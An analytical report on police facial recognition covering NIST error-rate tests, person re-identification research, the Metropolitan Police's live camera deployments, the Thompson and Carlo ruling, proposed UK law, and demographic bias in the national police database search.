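One-to-one comparisons show the same pattern. Another program used a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. When it compared men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, its false match rate ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

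The size of the gap depends heavily on the program. The Security Industry Association, which represents suppliers, points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the 2019 study named six suppliers whose search programs had undetectable differences in false positives, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. This evidence supports the association's conclusion that bias is not inherent in the technology, but it doesn't show whether a buyer is being offered one of those six programs. British police have encountered unequal error rates in their own national database.

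The industry's second argument is weaker. The Security Industry Association (2020) stresses that only four of 116 programs had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group of Americans in police photographs, and cites one program with a rate of 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for Black women. Those rates are small for a one-to-one check, but with a watchlist of 10,000 the program would return a stranger in 92 per cent of searches for Black men and in practically every search for Black women. A police force would set a much higher threshold for searching, which might shrink or widen the fourfold gap, so it would have to measure the rates for both groups again.

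A false match usually involves two people of the same sex and from the same region, so a watchlist dominated by one group will produce more false alerts for people of that group in the street than a mixed list of the same length. Error rates also depend on the population used to set the threshold. For part of its 2019 study, NIST set each program's threshold to give a fixed error rate for white men, then measured the error rates for other groups. A police force faces the same problem if it tunes its threshold on one population and uses it on another. In Hong Kong, where most residents are of East Asian descent, a threshold tuned on a mixed international set could produce far more false alerts than intended.

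Height may also explain some of the difference between men and women. NIST notes that the vertical angle between face and camera affects most programs, and that operators often do not adjust cameras for each person's height. A program's designers cannot fix any part of the difference that comes from how a camera is mounted.

Missed matches follow a different pattern and depend most on age. Grother reports results from a 2024 Clearview AI program that searched for people in a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, balanced by sex and age. Among people who were 12 to 15 years old in their gallery photograph and were searched for ten years later, it missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men. Programs are most accurate for people between 30 and 60. Men are easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Some programs do much better than this one, but a missing child's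 photograph still goes out of date faster than an adult's.

### What depends on the city instead of the program

NIST (2020) cautions that the low error rates come from mugshots taken with the subject's cooperation and an attendant present. A city filming people on a pavement has neither, but it can choose where to put its cameras. In NIST's video tests, the best programs of 2024 missed almost nobody at a boarding gate, where people pass one at a time close to the camera, but missed 5 per cent of people on an open concourse, with the same gallery size. A camera at the bottom of an escalator may therefore miss far fewer people than one high on a lamppost. When NIST released its first video results in 2017, Grother said that its figures were meant to inform such decisions, and that each application needed its own quantitative analysis.

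An accuracy test cannot determine whom the police should put on a watchlist. NIST's galleries come from archives, and every person in them counts equally, so the score is the same whether the program finds a murderer, a shoplifter or a journalist. The test also cannot detect that a police watchlist includes people whose warrants have expired or photographs that are 15 years old, although both would lead to stops that the police should not make.

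The test also doesn't cover the officer who checks the match. Grother describes the real system as the program plus the person reviewing its output, who also makes errors at some rate. Comparing two photographs of an unfamiliar face is hard, and reviewers may be tired, untrained or short of time. In a 2018 study that he cites, the best programs were far more accurate than students and about as good as trained examiners or better, but individual scores varied widely in every human group. People do better than programs when they know the person well, or when they can rule out a match from a small detail such as a mole. An officer with a stranger's photograph has only the second advantage, and only if the picture is sharp enough to show such details.

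Finally, the video test leaves out deliberate evasion. It cannot settle the Hong Kong police commissioner's claim that his force's system copes with disguises.

### Following a body when there is no face

NIST's video test also excludes matching by body, gait or clothing, though this may be the easiest way to follow someone across a city. The technique, called person re-identification, turns a picture of a whole person into a template and searches for the same person in footage from other cameras. It works from behind, at a distance and when the person is wearing a mask. It does not give the police a name, but if one camera along the route captures the face, a face search can link a name to the whole journey.

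*CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system for this purpose that uses the same components as a face program. A neural network learns from labelled pictures with a margin, as in ArcFace, but the margin varies with how spread out each person's pictures are. The system compares templates by cosine similarity and stores them in an HNSW or product quantisation index. The network also uses the cameras' approximate positions, so it can give more weight to cameras close to one another.

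Market-1501 is a standard collection showing 1,501 people filmed by six cameras outside a supermarket at a Chinese university. In searches of this collection, the first result was the right person 97.5 per cent of the time, and mean average precision was 96.5 per cent. When Fu and colleagues removed the camera positions, these figures fell to 95.2 and 94.1 per cent. On MSMT17, a larger and more varied collection, the full system reached 94.9 and 90.1 per cent.

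As with the Basra prototype, everyone the test searches for is in the gallery, so it cannot measure false positives. The collection of 1,501 people is also far smaller than a city's population, and by the arithmetic above, the number of lookalikes grows with the size of the gallery. A body template mostly captures clothing, so it helps for an hour or two and fails once the person changes clothes. The system does worst when something blocks most of the body, when the light is extreme, and when people wear nearly identical clothes, as they would at a school or a factory at closing time.

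An attacker who knows the neural network and can alter its input pictures does more damage. Changes too small for most people to notice cut the share of correct first results on Market-1501 from 97.5 to 45.2 per cent. The same attack cut the share for an older system, TransReID, to 3.7 per cent. Altering the pictures would be hard at a street camera, but easier for somebody who had broken into the network that carries the video.

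Fu and colleagues also add random noise to each stored template, so that anyone who obtains the templates learns less about the people in them. More noise increases privacy but makes searches less accurate. The noise protects people from a thief or a curious technician, but the operator can still use the system to find out where someone went next.

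## London's live facial recognition

NIST tests face search programs on footage it already holds. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) run a program from NEC, one of the suppliers NIST tests, on live crowds. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the length of the watchlist, the threshold, and the numbers of faces, alerts, false alerts and arrests for each deployment. In nearly 250 deployments from 6 January to 7 September, the program scanned about 4.1 million faces and produced about 2,400 alerts, 13 of which were confirmed false. The Met made about 1,260 arrests in these deployments.

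### From the van to the stop

Most deployments use a van that carries the cameras and computers. Officers park it on a busy street, put up a sign and work there for about five hours. In Croydon, in south London, the Met have also put cameras on lampposts and watch the pictures remotely, which frees the vans for use elsewhere. They switch these cameras on only while officers are in the area.

Officers draw up the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. It contains people wanted by the courts or the police, missing people, and people living under court conditions, such as registered sex offenders. The list's length hardly changes from place to place, although the Met call each list bespoke. On 6 January the list in Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 faces and the list in Harrow, in the north-west, had 16,834, so the Met seem to use one list for the whole of London with small changes.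 By the end of August it had more than 18,700 faces.

The system raises an alert when a similarity score reaches 0.64. Met policy allows a threshold as low as 0.6 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*), but officers used 0.64 at every deployment in the 2026 record.

A trained operator monitors the pictures, and officers on the street decide whether to stop the person. If they do, they check the person's identity and may then make an arrest, check that a sex offender is obeying a court order, or do nothing. According to a study in the journal Data & Policy, reported in SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, even a correct alert does not create the reasonable suspicion that officers need to detain someone. The person may therefore refuse to cooperate until officers have some other ground.

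If a face matches nobody, the system immediately deletes its template and blurs the image on the operator's screen, according to the judges' summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The Met delete the watchlist straight after the deployment. A Met officer cannot use the live system to look up where a resident went last month. Police in Hong Kong, by contrast, keep facial recognition data for up to 180 days.

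### From a carnival to the West End

The Met first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and made it part of ordinary policing in 2020. In August 2025 they said they would double the number of deployments, citing a £260 million budget shortfall that would mean losing 1,400 officers and 300 other staff. They made 61 arrests with the technology at that year's carnival. At the 2026 carnival, with cameras at four sites on each of two days, they scanned about 293,000 faces and made 129 arrests.

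The fixed cameras in Croydon began as a six-month pilot in October 2025. Officers ran 24 operations with cameras at both ends of the high street. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the police made 173 arrests and had one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026). In June 2026 the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, announced that the Met would install fixed cameras in Soho and the West End, the shopping and theatre district around Oxford Street, by the end of the year. The Met say they will move the cameras as crime moves, and want local councils to help choose more places from 2027. A body representing West End businesses welcomed the plan and said it was exploring ways to fund it.

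Moving the cameras from Croydon to Oxford Street would mean scanning more than four times as many people for each arrest, if recent rates hold. In three van deployments at Oxford Circus in 2026, the Met scanned about 131,000 faces and made ten arrests, or one for every 13,000 faces. In twelve deployments on Croydon's North End between January and March, it scanned about 262,000 faces and made 89 arrests, or one for every 2,900. The West End has far more visitors, and most of them are not on any watchlist.

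### One false alert, two percentages

The Metropolitan Police usually divide false alerts by the number of faces that pass the camera. In the year to September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces, had ten false alerts and made 962 arrests. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent. Critics more often divide by the number of alerts, because alerts lead officers to stop people. By that measure, 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025.

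Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that the system will wrongly pick out a given passer-by. The second gives the chance that a given alert is wrong, which depends heavily on how many people from the watchlist walk past.

| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | 3.5 million | about 2,200 | 12 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 180 |
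| Met, January to early September 2026 | 4.1 million | about 2,400 | 13 | 1 in 313,000 | 1 in 190 |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1 |
| Sussex Police, three months | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | none seen | none seen |

The third row covers a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, using June figures from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, with one false match and no arrests. Its false alerts per face scanned were about as rare as the Met's, but the only alert in the June figures was wrong.

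The lack of arrests is harder to explain than the false alert. At the Met's rate of one alert for every 1,700 or so faces, half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts. Chance cannot account for a gap that size. The railway force may have used a short watchlist or one full of people who do not use those stations, or its cameras may have missed people. The published counts fit any of these explanations.

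The Met's figures need some caution too. The number of faces is an estimate, and a commuter who passes twice presumably counts twice. The force also lists about 40 of its alerts in 2026 as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, about 2 per cent of alerts were false, which is still low but four times the 0.5 per cent the Met would report.

### The people the cameras miss

The Met's records do not include people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, because nobody knows they were there. Measuring how often the system misses people requires a test that sends known people past the cameras and counts how many it finds.

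In a 2023 study for the Met and South Wales Police, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested how many people on a watchlist the system finds. Around 400 volunteers whose photographs were on the watchlist walked through ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, the system found 89 per cent of them. If the Met's cameras did as well in 2026, when they made roughly 2,400 correct alerts, they missed about 300 other people on the list. The real number is probably higher, because the Met now use a higher threshold.

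A fall in false alerts therefore doesn't prove that the system has improved. A force could cut its false alerts to almost nothing, and publish excellent figures, by raising the threshold until the cameras hardly ever found anyone. Arrests would fall, but nobody could tell whether that was because of the threshold or because fewer wanted people had walked past the cameras.

### How little a single false alert proves

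Rowley stressed that the Croydon pilot had produced only one false alert "among hundreds of thousands of people". The count is good news, but a single event says little about how often such events happen. If the true rate of false alerts per face is r, then n faces should produce λ = n × r of them on average, and the chance of seeing at most one is

```
P(0 or 1) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)
```

The Croydon pilot is compatible with any true false-alert rate between one in 84,000 and one in 18 million, and the higher rate is more than 200 times the lower. At the higher rate, 470,000 faces would produce an average of 5.6 false alerts, and the formula gives a chance of about 2.5 per cent of seeing no more than one. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing at least one would also be about 2.5 per cent.

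With the 13 false alerts in the whole 2026 record, the same reasoning gives a much narrower range for the false alert rate, between about one in 180,000 and one in 590,000. At the middle figure of one in 313,000, Croydon would be expected to have one or two false alerts. The pilot's result is therefore in line with the Met's other deployments and is no evidence that fixed cameras are more accurate than vans.

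Smaller forces have even less evidence. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police described the technology as "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts. But if one alert in 20 were wrong on average, 61 correct alerts in a row would still happen about 4 per cent of the time. In Peterborough, in the east of England, scanning 56,534 faces produced ten alerts. Even if all ten were correct, the underlying false-alert rate could be as high as one in 19,000 faces, 16 times the Met's.

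Even at the Met's false alert rate, ten sites as busy as Oxford Circus, each scanning 50,000 faces a day, would produce nearly 600 false alerts a year.

### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly picked out in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

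Ten false alerts are a small sample, but whether it is surprising that eight were for Black people depends on the comparison group. At the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black. If the passers-by had matched that figure and the system had made mistakes at the same rate for everyone, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about four in a million. The Met tend to deploy in places with larger Black populations, so 13.5 per cent is too low. But even if 40 per cent of passers-by were Black, as in Thornton Heath, the chance would be about one in 80. Black people would have to make up about half of the crowd for it to reach one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Met's statement can be right only if the crowds had that makeup or if the force compared the false alerts with something other than the crowd, such as the people who set off correct alerts.

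The software may not be the only reason Black passers-by get more false alerts, since a watchlist with many Black faces also produces more of them. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, argued to SE Londoner that the lists themselves fall more heavily on ethnic minorities. The cause matters for the Met because new software would not correct an unbalanced list.

The location of the cameras adds to the imbalance. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger Black populations than average, the Assembly reports. The Met says it deploys the cameras where crime is high, and that these areas are often also poor. However, SE Londoner found that the arrests do not follow the distribution of offences across London.

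### What the 2023 test established

The National Physical Laboratory designed its test to detect differences by race, age and sex. At a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 images, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds the system made more false matches among Black people than among white or Asian people.

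The Met have relied on the first of those two findings ever since. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who earlier reviewed the Met's own trials, told The Guardian that the sample was far too small to support it. The cameras ran for 34.5 hours in sunny weather, at four sites in London and one in Cardiff, and about 130,000 people passed them. At one false match in 6,000, a crowd that size yields about 20 false matches, which the laboratory then had to divide by race, age and sex. With so few in each group, the test could easily miss even a twofold difference, so the "not statistically significant" result reflects the size of the test more than the software.

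The Met's watchlist is now nearly twice as long as the one in that calculation, which alone should almost double the number of false alerts. Instead, the false alert rate on the street in 2026 was about 50 times lower than in the test. The higher threshold probably explains most of the fall, though the Met's count may also leave out mistakes that no officer checked. If the threshold is the cause, it also narrows the gap between groups that appeared in laboratory tests at low settings, but it makes the system miss more people. A new test at 0.64, with a longer list and in bad weather, would settle both points. The government says it commissioned independent testing of the software in the vans it funds.

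### Arrests are not the same as less crime

Arrest counts are the Met's strongest evidence, and some of the arrests are hard to object to. At the 2025 carnival the cameras picked out a man the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman, and whom ordinary policing had not found. In January 2025 officers in south London stopped a 73-year-old registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

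A count of arrests still leaves out what would have happened without the cameras. Some of these people would have missed a court date, come to an officer's attention and gone to prison a month later anyway. For them, the cameras brought prison forward by a month and saved officers' time, which is worth something but less than "962 arrests" suggests. The count also leaves out what the officers beside the van would have done with those hours. SE Londoner quotes Garbett, who has a health service background, as saying that output numbers alone would never be enough in the health service to decide whether to continue with something.

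During the Croydon pilot, recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months of the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The police made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of deployment, so the cameras were on for about 100 of the roughly 4,400 hours in the six months. If the cameras caused the fall, most of it happened while they were switched off, either because the arrests removed a few very active offenders or because the cameras deterred others. Either is possible, since 173 is a lot of arrests for one town centre.

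But the fall in crime could have other explanations. Crime may have fallen across London in the same months. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Met chose Croydon partly because its crime was high, and places chosen after a bad year tend to improve the next year, whatever the police do. Each deployment also brought extra officers onto the street. The Met point out that 61 per cent of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, but one would expect that of people who live or shop there.

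A comparison group would separate these explanations. The Met could, for example, take 20 similar town centres, choose ten by lottery to get the cameras, and send the same number of officers without cameras to the other ten. If crime fell more in the first ten, and did not rise in the streets next to them, the difference could be credited to the cameras. Police forces have run similar randomised trials of extra patrols in crime hotspots for decades. The Met have published no such comparison for Croydon. In January 2026 they also credited the technology with a part in London's record-low murder rate. That claim has the same weakness, since murder has many causes and there is no matching city without cameras to compare with London. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which the committee of MPs opened on 25 November, will look at whether new police technologies deliver the benefits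 that forces expect.

### Bridges and the first limits

Britain has no statute on live facial recognition. The police rely on their general power to prevent and detect crime, together with human rights, data protection and equality law. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, brought the first legal challenge to this. He believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest.

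In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour. It found that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the technology. The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was also deficient. Nor had the force done enough to find out whether the software was biased, as required by the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. But the judges did not accept that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. Forces could still use the technology under better rules, and the Met wrote its own with the ruling in mind.

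### Thompson, Carlo and the ruling of April 2026

On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. SE Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. Raising the similarity score required for a match only partly prevents mistakes between siblings.

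The Met say that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert, and that the six people officers stopped by mistake in the year to September 2025 could leave within five minutes. Thompson's case is only just consistent with the first claim, and it shows how much the length of a mistaken stop depends on the officers involved. The officers who stopped him believed the alert even though he had documents with him.

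Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. Carlo says she has stayed away from protests and public events because of the cameras. The two argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 gave officers so much choice over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition that it did not count as law, though they did not argue that the technology is unlawful in itself. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life, expression or assembly to have a basis in law.

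On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. The judges noted that under the policy officers may deploy the cameras in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. Officers may put only certain kinds of people on the watchlist, and senior officers must authorise each deployment and weigh its effect on protest and free expression. The judges held that these limits, taken together, leave little room for arbitrary decisions.

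The definition of a hotspot mattered most. William Page of Birmingham Law School explains on the legal blog Inforrm that the Met divide London into a grid of hexagons and score each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter of their local police command's area count as hotspots. The Met then also consider what they call operational experience. The claimants thought this phrase let officers rely on hunches, but the judges read it as the force's collective knowledge. Because hexagons are ranked only against others in the same command area, quiet suburbs have hotspots as well as violent districts.

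The judges explicitly left several questions undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not consider whether the benefits justify scanning millions of people. They also did not bring a claim under the equality duty, which was one of the arguments Bridges had won on. Page calls this a missed opportunity, given the evidence on where the vans go. The court accepted that officers may have used the same watchlist at two places, but treated this as a question about how the Met apply the policy, which the case did not cover. It also refused to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, calling the issue speculation. Two months later Rowley announced the West End plan and cited the ruling to support it.

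The ruling therefore establishes that the Met's rules are clear enough, but a force could follow clear rules and still scan too many people for too little benefit. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

### The case for the cameras and the case against

The police see live facial recognition as a more accurate way to do what officers have always tried to do from briefing sheets and memory, which is to spot wanted people in a crowd. In their view, people who are not on the list lose only a fraction of a second of privacy, because their data is deleted at once, and this loss must be weighed against the harm to victims of the people who are on it. *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports Rowley's argument that criminals are quick to use new technology and that the police will fail if they may not do the same. Budget cuts strengthen the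 argument, since a van can look for 18,000 people and a patrol cannot. Officers, not the software, decide whom to arrest. The Met also cite a survey in which 85 per cent of Londoners backed the technology, though the question was about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk, which are uses that few would oppose.

Critics are concerned first with people who are not on the watchlist. The police are not allowed to stop everyone in a street and demand their papers, and Big Brother Watch argues that checking everyone's face amounts to much the same thing, with millions of people treated as suspects. Deleting the data afterwards does not change this, because the check has already happened. People who know that the police may identify them at a demonstration may stay at home, and accuracy figures do not measure this effect. In 2025, the Met scanned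 10,000 people for every three arrests, and Big Brother Watch points out that most of the people the Met flagged were not wanted for arrest.

They also object to who decides. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) says the technology has spread across police forces without any specific legislation. Liberty, another civil liberties group, also objects to children being on watchlists and to a lack of real oversight. Local votes have had little effect. Newham council, in east London, voted unanimously in 2023 to suspend the technology, and Islington's council called for the same in 2024. The Met did not use it in Islington in 2025, but its 2026 record lists deployments there at Angel and Highbury Corner, and several in Newham.

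The police case for scanning is strongest when the watchlist is a short list of dangerous people. The objectors' case is strongest against a long list used everywhere, and the Met's list is long and used almost everywhere. Whether the scanning is proportionate depends largely on who is on the list, but the published record gives only its length.

### Watchdogs and a promised law

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, currently has the most direct say of any regulator. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it supported police use of the technology provided that forces were lawful, proportionate and transparent, and insisted that data protection law stay at the centre of any new rules. In August 2026 it called on forces to follow its recommendations and improve their data governance, according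 to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

The government ran a consultation on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and replied on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises compulsory testing for bias, a legal code of practice, with a separate code for shops and other businesses, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office is also spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

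One of the promised limits would restrict police very little. They could use the technology only where they believe that wanted people could be present, but with 18,000 people on the list, that is true of almost any busy street in London. Of the Met's nearly 250 deployments in eight months of 2026, only two produced no alert, in Leytonstone and Shoreditch, and fewer than 3,000 people passed the camera at each. The rule would have stopped only those two deployments. A cap on the length of the list, or a minimum seriousness for the offences on it, would restrict police more.

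William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises the government on these systems. He supports the plan, but on 17 November he asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a given technology works, and whether the new watchdog will have enough money. Ministers had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, and the West End cameras were due within weeks.

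## Britain's national police database and its unequal error rates

The Met's vans look for known people in a crowd, while a face search of the Police National Database compares a picture of someone the police cannot name with about 19 million stored photographs. An inquiry recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham, in eastern England, in 2002, and the government created the database in response. It opened in 2011 and gained a face search in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test that showed how unequal the search's errors are.

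### Who is in the gallery and who searches it

The gallery consists of custody images, which are photographs police take of people detained at a police station. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that it includes large numbers of people who were never charged. Some forces have also searched the passport database, which holds photographs of more than 45 million people, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office.

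Trained operators in every police force and the National Crime Agency can run a search. The search image is usually a still from a security camera, phone, dashcam or doorbell, or a picture from social media. The operator checks the list of possible matches. If a face seems to match, an investigating officer also reviews it and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Officially, the result is intelligence to follow up, not evidence.

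UK forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. They ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of those returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the police inspectorate. That percentage does not measure how often the right person was on the list. The Met searched the database 31,078 times in 2023–24 and Police Scotland 3,813 times, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. In 2025 the inspectorate recommended that forces search the database before closing any investigation that has a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

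### The test of December 2025

The database uses a program from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory measured the program's errors in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Each posed for police-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The pictures were far sharper than most security footage, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

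The gallery held about 180,000 of the Met's custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold applied, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the gallery.

The table gives the results with a threshold. The second column is the false negative identification rate, and the others are false positive identification rates.

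| Threshold | Missed, all groups | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Men | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 7.3% | 18.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 71.6% |

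At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for White people. That ratio is fragile, because 0.04 per cent of the roughly 1,600 searches for White volunteers amounts to about one false match. The ratio falls to ten at 0.75 and a little over four at 0.70, but the gap in the number of mistakes grows. In 1,000 searches for each group, the program would return a stranger about 55 times for Black people and less than once for White people at 0.80, and 510 times against 116 at 0.70. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the program look fairer when judged by the ratio, even though it brings more Black people under suspicion.

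The difference between the sexes at 0.80 comes almost entirely from Black women, whose rate was 9.9 per cent, against 0.4 per cent for Black men. Among Asian people men had the higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. At 0.75 and below, women had higher rates than men in all three groups. The rate at 0.80 was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 per cent) than for those over 41 (0.1 per cent).

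A false positive harms the person wrongly returned from the gallery, who is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the unknown person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned at a threshold of 0.70 if the probes had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black and Asian people made up about 17 per cent of those arrests but would be 56 per cent of the people wrongly placed at the top of the lists.

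The test figures cannot be carried over directly to the real gallery, which is not balanced and is about 100 times larger. A gallery with more White men would return more of them by mistake, and a larger gallery produces many more false candidates at the same threshold. The test found no errors in 3,914 searches at 0.90, but the true rate could still be one in 1,300, which could become about one in 13 in a gallery 100 times the size. Blurred street pictures also change the scores, in ways that a test on sharp photographs cannot measure.

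### A higher threshold for a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, to trace what followed. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic" had become of little use, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

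At today's rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the change would have deprived the police of about 10,500 candidate lists a month. Whether that was a real loss depends on how many of those lists contained the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false positives and lost only 2.4 per cent of the right people. Most of the lost leads were worthless if street pictures behaved the same way, but they probably don't, because a grainy picture of the right person often scores low. The forces may therefore have had a point. They could have checked by following up a sample of the lost lists and counting how many led to the right person. The evidence in the council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, is the fall in matches and the forces' complaints.

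Fussey, the criminologist who doubted the Met's 2023 test, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The equality duty makes the reversal harder to defend. South Wales Police lost the Bridges case partly because they had not done enough to find out whether their software was biased. With the national database, the police had found the bias and gave up a setting that reduced it.

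The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose the threshold now in use, but the Home Office says that at the police's setting the program finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99 per cent of searches. In the test, the rate was above 99 per cent at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75, 99.0 per cent at 0.80 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85. The police's threshold is therefore probably no higher than about 0.80, at which one search in ten for Black women returned a stranger. That error rate is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the program is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

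The ICO also did not know of the bias until the last week of November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs learned of it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. In practice, the regulator could not ask whether the lower threshold was lawful while forces were running hundreds of thousands of searches with it.

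### The promised replacement

The government's remedy is a different program. Biometric Update's *UK publishes tender for police facial recognition* reports that the government put a new national face-matching service out to tender in July 2024. That was two months before police chiefs heard about the bias, so the purchase was not originally a response to it. The government chose a program from IDEMIA, the French supplier that did well in NIST's test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that this program is highly accurate at settings where error rates do not differ significantly between groups. Trials with police were due in early 2026.

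It is unclear whether forces have switched. In November 2026 the inspectorate was still reporting an algorithm that more often wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That suggests the old program was still in use during the inspection. Police would still decide the settings of a new program, since the Home Office lets them change these later. A force that finds a fair setting unproductive could ask for a lower one again.

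### Where the gap comes from

The unequal error rates are usually attributed to training images. A network learns to tell apart the people it trains on, so if few of them are Black women, it learns little about what distinguishes one Black woman from another. It then produces similar templates for two strangers, and their score looks like a match. POST names a lack of diversity in training data as a source of bias in police systems. The remedy is a better program, and NIST found some with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. But developers need millions of labelled photographs of people from the underrepresented groups, which raises its own privacy problems, and a police force can only buy the finished program. The British replacement had taken at least two years by the time the inspectors reported.

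A camera sets its brightness for the whole scene, so a dark-skinned face against a bright shop window can come out as a nearly uniform patch. This leaves the program with less detail and lowers the person's score against their own custody image, so poor exposure should mainly cause misses. It is a less likely explanation for the false positives in the laboratory's test, where the faces were large and in focus. Police can improve the lighting in custody suites, but they don't control a stranger's doorbell camera. They could refuse poor probes, but they would then run fewer searches, and if dark faces failed the quality check more often, crimes by and against Black people might go unsolved more often too. Inspectors found that operators were instead submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them.

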